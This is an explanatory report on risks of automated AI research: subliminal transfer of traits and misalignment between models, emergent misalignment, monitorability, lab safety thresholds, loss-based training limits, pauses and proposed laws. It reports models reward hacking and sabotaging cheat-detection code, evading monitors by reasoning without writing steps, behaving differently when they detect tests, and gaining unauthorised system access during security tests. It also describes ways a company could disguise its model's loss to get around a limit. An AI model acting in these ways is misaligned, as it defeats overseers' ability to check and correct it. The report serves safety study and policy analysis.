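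Removing every trace of a fault from the training data can fail to stop it from passing to the next model. Alex Cloud and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Experimenters use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any reply containing anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts out as the same model without the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal after training, it says "cat" much more often than before.

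The explanation lies in the shared starting point. Let both models start with weights θ, and let the teacher's weights be θ + Δ, where Δ is the change that produced the trait. If Δ is small, the teacher's output on some input differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each weight affects that output. One small training step towards the teacher's output, with a squared-error loss and learning rate η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

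$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Training on number lists moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the teacher's preference for cats is part of the difference between them. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, its J is different too, and the argument no longer holds.

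This result covers only one small training step and does not predict how strong the effect will be. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines longer training in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and attributes the transfer to training steps that keep pointing towards the teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning on seven new tasks, so the effect isn't limited to animals and numbers.

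In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful behaviour can pass from teacher to student by the same route as a harmless fondness for cats. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models to give bad answers to one kind of request, such as requests for medical advice, and used them as teachers. The students started from the original Llama and trained on harmless prompts. In one version, the student imitated the teacher's answers after another model had removed any that looked misaligned. In a second, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored each token. In a third, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

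The table gives the share of test answers that were coherent but harmful. The original model scored 6.7% and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

| What the student learned from | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's filtered answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

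Filtering did not stop the transfer, and neither did removing bad answers from the second version, where the student wrote the text itself. A faulty model can therefore influence its successor through scores alone. Ordinary grading probably passes on less, because a judge model usually gives a single grade, which carries much less information than a score for every token.

The students that imitated filtered answers ended up with about two-thirds of the teachers' added misalignment, or a quarter when the data was mathematics. If every generation passed on two-thirds, and by this route alone, only about an eighth would remain after five generations. Nobody has established that this fraction stays the same over a real series of models, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists persistence through repeated distillation as a question for future work.

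Askin and colleagues also found that well-behaved teachers could reverse the process, bringing misaligned students back almost to the level of the original model, even though the training prompts had nothing to do with safety. The repair was more complete than the damage had been, possibly because these models had gone through extensive safety training before the experiment. A laboratory that can identify a trustworthy model may therefore be able to use it to repair others.

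### Where the transfer fails

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. The open-model experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size depends on its rank. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks. A student meant to pick up a preference for wolves mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32 and 10.3% after training at rank 512. The effect disappeared when training could change all the weights. Without the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

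These results weaken the case that frontier models pass on traits in this way, but they don't settle it. Cloud and colleagues got reliable transfer with GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service trains models. Askin and colleagues used LoRA too, so their results can't show what happens when all the weights change. But their student models learned from ordinary answers to ordinary questions, which are closer to real training data than lists of numbers. Repeating their experiment with full fine-tuning would help show how much laboratories should worry.

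The most promising way to break this link is to give the student a different base model from the teacher's. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* says the transfer does not occur in that case, while *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found it substantially weaker but still present. Rewording the data is less reliable. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits can still pass to the student after faithful paraphrasing, and even through text that contradicts them.

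A successor pretrained from scratch should therefore inherit few hidden traits from its predecessor. But laboratories often build several releases on the same pretrained base. A new base also doesn't protect against faults that are visible in the training text. If a model's research reports regularly overstate its results, any model trained on those reports can learn the habit by ordinary imitation. Filtering helps against such faults because a careful reader can check the reports' claims against the logs.

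### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A narrow fault in one model can become a broad one. In one experiment, a model trained only to write insecure code also began to endorse AI dominance and extremist politics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Similarly, each teacher in the Llama experiments had learned to give bad answers to one kind of request but also gave them to other kinds. In a larger set of tests, Askin and colleagues found that bad behaviour spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries.

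Reward hacking can arise by accident whenever a test has a loophole. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks from the company's own training also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. It sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. According to Askin and colleagues, filtering out the episodes that contained reward hacking did not stop later training from passing on the misalignment.

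This makes reward hacking a more serious problem for automated AI research than the wasted effort suggests. An agent that learns to exploit a timer while speeding up a kernel may behave differently when it later grades answers or writes safety tests. Closing loopholes before training should work better than deleting the evidence of cheating afterwards. The Anthropic researchers also found that when the training prompt said cheating was acceptable for the task, the model still cheated, but the behaviour spread much less to other tasks. This is probably because cheating with permission does not teach a model to be dishonest in general.

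### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second check helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Let each of two checkers miss a share m of the faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m\,(1-m)$$

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults (m = 0.2), together they let 4% through when their misses are independent and 12% when the correlation between them is 0.5. If they always miss the same faults, the second checker adds nothing and 20% get through. Suppose each fault would lead to ten in the next generation without checking. The growth factor is then 0.4 with independent checkers and 1.2 with a correlation of 0.5.

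Language models make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in 2025 and found that, on one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Using another company's model as a judge should therefore help, though perhaps less as models improve.

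In Zhou's tests, too, a panel drawn from three model families did much worse than a single judge that first solved each problem itself. So how a checker works may matter more than who made it. Running a program or repeating an experiment can expose a fault that every model misses when reading the write-up.

### More work than people can read

All checking gets harder as agents produce more. In August 2026, the monitor that checks the actions of Anthropic's internal agents beforehand blocked roughly 21,000 of them, a tiny share of the total. Later review flags between one and two of every thousand agent activities for a closer look, according to IT之家, but people read only about 50 transcripts a week.

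A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many bad actions. Adding known bad actions to the logs would help show which is true. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators work within the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

A problem can go unnoticed for months, as an episode from that summer shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed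 the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read them all, and 77 to read those Claude reviewed. Only an AI could do this job, but Claude was looking for misconduct by Claude, so it could miss problems because of any blind spots the reviewer shared with the model under review.

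The delay in finding a fault matters as much as the volume. In April, agents running Opus 4.6 carried out Anthropic's experiment in automated alignment research, months before anyone knew about the January incident. Nothing suggests that the incident affected that work, and the configuration error was a human mistake. But if a serious fault in a model took seven months to find, the model could have contributed to several successors by then.

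### Models become harder to monitor

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well others can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is often another model, which reads an agent's actions and written reasoning.

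*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews and other evidence to assess how such oversight might change. AISI then tracked the properties that this oversight depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

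Without writing down its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot check steps the model never writes down. Recent models could also more precisely control what they wrote when told to, and in simulated tests some were more likely than older models to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

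The tests are limited because they gave models explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often such behaviour occurs in normal use. However, developers report similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra. Testing before release may also be getting less reliable, because a model that detects a test may behave differently in real work. In one pre-release test, the possibility of being evaluated came up in 96% of Claude Mythos 5.2's runs.

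AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In the example where each fault leads to two more, reducing the share caught from 60% to 40% was enough to make the number of faults grow instead of shrink. If monitoring caught fewer faults, developers would have to catch more by other means, such as checking results directly or limiting what agents can change.

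### Whether safety research keeps pace

OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that automated researchers will help to solve these problems. Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's essay suggests that future models might have good enough alignment and judgement to find solutions that people have missed, or to halt development if they find none. Agents have already repaired measurable faults in small models. The success of well-behaved teacher models in undoing misalignment suggests that some repairs may take little effort.

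Critics answer that alignment results are harder to check than capability results. A timer can confirm that a kernel runs faster, but no comparable test shows that a model will behave well in a situation nobody has tried. Automated research could therefore produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, as Bowkis and colleagues warned. Alignment research might fall further behind capability research even if both speed up.

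Amdahl's law gives a sense of how far alignment research could fall behind capability research. Suppose agents do the easily checked part of any research ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. If that part makes up 80% of capability research, capability research speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. If it makes up only 40% of alignment research, the factor is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6. In one calendar year, capabilities would advance by about 3.6 years at the old pace and alignment by about 1.6.

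The shares in this example are invented, and researchers can change the real ones by turning vague questions about alignment into tasks with a score. A better score does not guarantee better behaviour outside the test, though. Laboratories can also choose to slow capability work. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Kahn finds this hard to reconcile with Pachocki's case for training smarter models quickly. The two positions conflict if only stronger models can do much of the safety work. If current models are already good enough to do it, a laboratory could use them while holding back stronger ones.

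Anthropic's use of computing power offers a little evidence of its priorities. In one week of July 2026, safety research used about 6% of the company's computing for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion of that computing used for AI-driven work, IT之家 reports. This suggests that safety researchers are no slower than their colleagues to hand work to agents. Anthropic considers both figures conservative, because they leave out work that improves safety and capability together, and safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model. Neither figure measures progress. A more direct measure would compare the time a laboratory takes to find and fix a serious fault with the time it takes to build the next model.

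## Thresholds and limits on automated AI research

A laboratory could choose to slow down if it is building its next model faster than it can find and fix the faults in the current one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each tried to define in advance when automated research would call for extra precautions. Their published safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities and set a threshold for each.

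| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | One year brings as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
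| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

The lower thresholds mainly trigger stronger protection against theft, since anyone who stole such a model could automate research too. Anthropic's lower threshold also required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Google DeepMind reviews safety before using such a model widely inside the company as well as before release, because a model can speed up research without being released. OpenAI's higher threshold has the strictest consequence, a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

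In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also promised to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, whatever competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if it was leading the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant, and it would publish regular risk reports. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. The rewritten threshold covers AI that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large and excellent research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI.

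A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but each company still writes its own thresholds and can revise them.

### Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

In early 2026, none of the three companies had declared that a model had crossed its research threshold. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach the lower of its thresholds. Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold, but it was unsure enough to publish a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work.

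Since then, the evidence has come closer to matching the wording of some thresholds. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did in the year and a half before. That resembles the two years of progress in one described in Anthropic's 2025 threshold, but the threshold's baseline is the average rate from 2018 to 2024.

Whether OpenAI passes its test of a fivefold speed-up depends on the measure. The company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, which would pass, but the broader capability indices show no change in trend at that time. The framework's example of a new generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would hardly show up on the loss curve because both models had about the same loss as GPT-4o.

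Outsiders can check such judgements only if the company lets them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses Anthropic's February risk report using a draft of the company's internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. For the October assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

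### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve in November partly to support a proposal that developers agree on a series of limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The milestone for crossing it might be a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

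*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting transformative new capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. At the pace since February, OpenAI's loss would cross that range in less than seven weeks, so companies would need to agree on the milestone well before they reached it.

A limit on loss has an advantage over the more familiar limit on computing power because it covers both better methods and more chips, which each lower the loss. A fixed limit on computing allows stronger models as methods improve. If training efficiency triples every year, then after two years a given amount of computing can do what once took nine times as much. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan notes in his December reply.

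Companies can't compare their published numbers directly, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 70 on the same passage. If one cuts it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second appears to be far past the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, provided everyone used the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily prepare a shared test set.

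### Getting around the limit

A company could stay under the limit by making its model's loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Any test passage containing a Z would give that model an infinite loss, because the model assigns the correct token a probability of zero.

An auditor would notice a missing letter, but subtler tricks are possible. Suppose a model moved a tenth of the probability it gives each sensible token to meaningless ones. Its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which would hide eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate, but its first choice of token would not change. Auditors with access to the model could correct for this. They would find it harder to judge a company that had changed its training data or objective, since the company might have good reasons for the change.

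Even an honestly reported loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's example that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's capability scale, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable model, first.

If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more staff and chips into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make misalignment more likely. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where models earn rewards. It has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues add that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then build smarter systems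 without breaking the limit.

Companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train. Lorica highlights this problem in Kaplan's reply. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused progress an overhang. If training efficiency tripled during a one-year limit, the first model trained afterwards could get three times as much from the same chips. A thief, or a company that broke the agreement, could make the same jump earlier.

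Limits on other quantities create overhangs too. A company that moves chips out of research can move them back later, and one that must wait before using a finished model has a stronger model in reserve. Larsen and colleagues still favour Pachocki's proposal, because the delay provides time and companies might lift the limit only gradually. They would prefer that it also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, and they note that it doesn't specify who would judge whether a company has complied.

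### Measuring automation from outside

Kaplan wants companies to track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models' ability to evade monitoring. It found that monitoring was getting harder, so Pachocki's milestone may be moving further away while companies approach the limit.

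For the third, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from March 2026, proposes 14 metrics. Companies have published figures that resemble several of them.

| Proposed metric | What it could reveal | A related published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Whether AI speeds up capability research more than safety research | Anthropic's poll of 130 people, which gave one figure for all its research teams |
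| Use of computing | How much goes to AI-driven work, and for what purpose | Anthropic's shares for one week in July 2026 |
| Researchers' time | Whether people spend the time they save on oversight | OpenAI's ratio of agent hours to human hours, which doesn't show what people do |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many errors by AI got past the checks | Anthropic's test of its code reviewer on old bugs, in code that people had written |
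| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems act against their overseers | Anthropic's account of four cases of unauthorised access, which happened in security tests |

The paper recommends reading the metrics together. If a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in AI-written work, that would be much more worrying than either change alone. Some figures would help competitors, so the paper suggests that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. One candidate for this treatment is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of staff. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive.

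The CSET workshop report from January also called for better evidence on research automation and suggested transparency measures to get it. In September, Anthropic published measurements of how much research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it uses its computing power. The outside evaluators it plans to admit would also monitor such figures. Nearly all the published numbers come from the companies themselves, a weakness that outside monitoring would address.

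### Pausing, and proving it

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training in the late summer of 2026, after security incidents involving their agents. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter that asked for government help in building a mechanism to slow frontier development. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours of its publication, and Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were among the signatories. The pauses were voluntary, so either company can resume training when it chooses.

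In its June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wrote that a joint pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. One company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic argued that this would mostly change which company was in the lead.

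Verification is the hardest part. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and a company that secretly carried on could overtake the rest. The essay cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but such arrangements took decades to build. Automated research makes verification harder because an agent improving the next model and an agent serving a customer can run on the same chips and use the same model, so measuring a data centre's electricity use would not distinguish them.

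*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of work, the user, and the model or data involved. The company would also classify each job by whether it advances capabilities and publish the totals, which auditors could check. In the paper's example, capabilities research uses 66% of computing without a slowdown and 20% with one.

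They concede that companies under pressure could cheat the basic version, but estimate that extra measures would limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%, still far below 66%. The larger problem is that efficiency keeps improving. If it kept tripling every year, the remaining 20% would accomplish as much after 13 months as the original 66% did. With fewer experiments, efficiency would probably improve more slowly, but a cap on computing would still need to tighten over time.

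Another option is a deployment lag, a compulsory wait between finishing a model and using it for further AI research. In Burtsev's model of feedback between generations, the effect of an improvement doubles in about ten months with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle. Adding a three-month lag would raise that to about 15 months. The gains would still compound. The company would also need to show that nobody had used the new model early.

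Anthropic's position has become less favourable to a pause since June. The June essay called the option to pause good for the world, but in November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. He proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well instead of arguing for it. A reader who doubts that anyone yet knows how to build such systems safely has less reason to prefer a speed limit to a stop.

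The main US agreement so far is voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the companies also agreed to establish safety standards. Altman thinks a discussion of limits based on loss could contribute to those standards.

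### Writing a ban into law

No US federal law bans recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI. Casar has since called for the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

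A narrower ban would still have to separate recursive self-improvement from ordinary engineering. If the law covered any AI system that helps build its successor, it would prohibit training on model-written data, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini and most of the code that Anthropic now merges. It would also cover a university group whose coding agent edits its own prompts. Lawmakers could exempt projects that use less than a set amount of computing, but they would have to revise that threshold regularly as training became cheaper.

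A ban on AI research without human involvement would be narrower and easier to enforce, since an inspector could check whether a person had approved each step. But companies could comply by having someone approve changes too quickly to understand them. This is likely, because agents already produce far more work than people can review.

Lawmakers could instead ban systems that speed up AI research by more than a set factor. This rule is closest to what worries people about recursive self-improvement, and a company could not avoid it by having a human sign off. But a court would need to know how much of any acceleration came from AI and how much from new chips, more staff or a delayed project. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only put the total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the legal maximum were a doubling, a court could not tell from that estimate whether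 Anthropic had broken the law.
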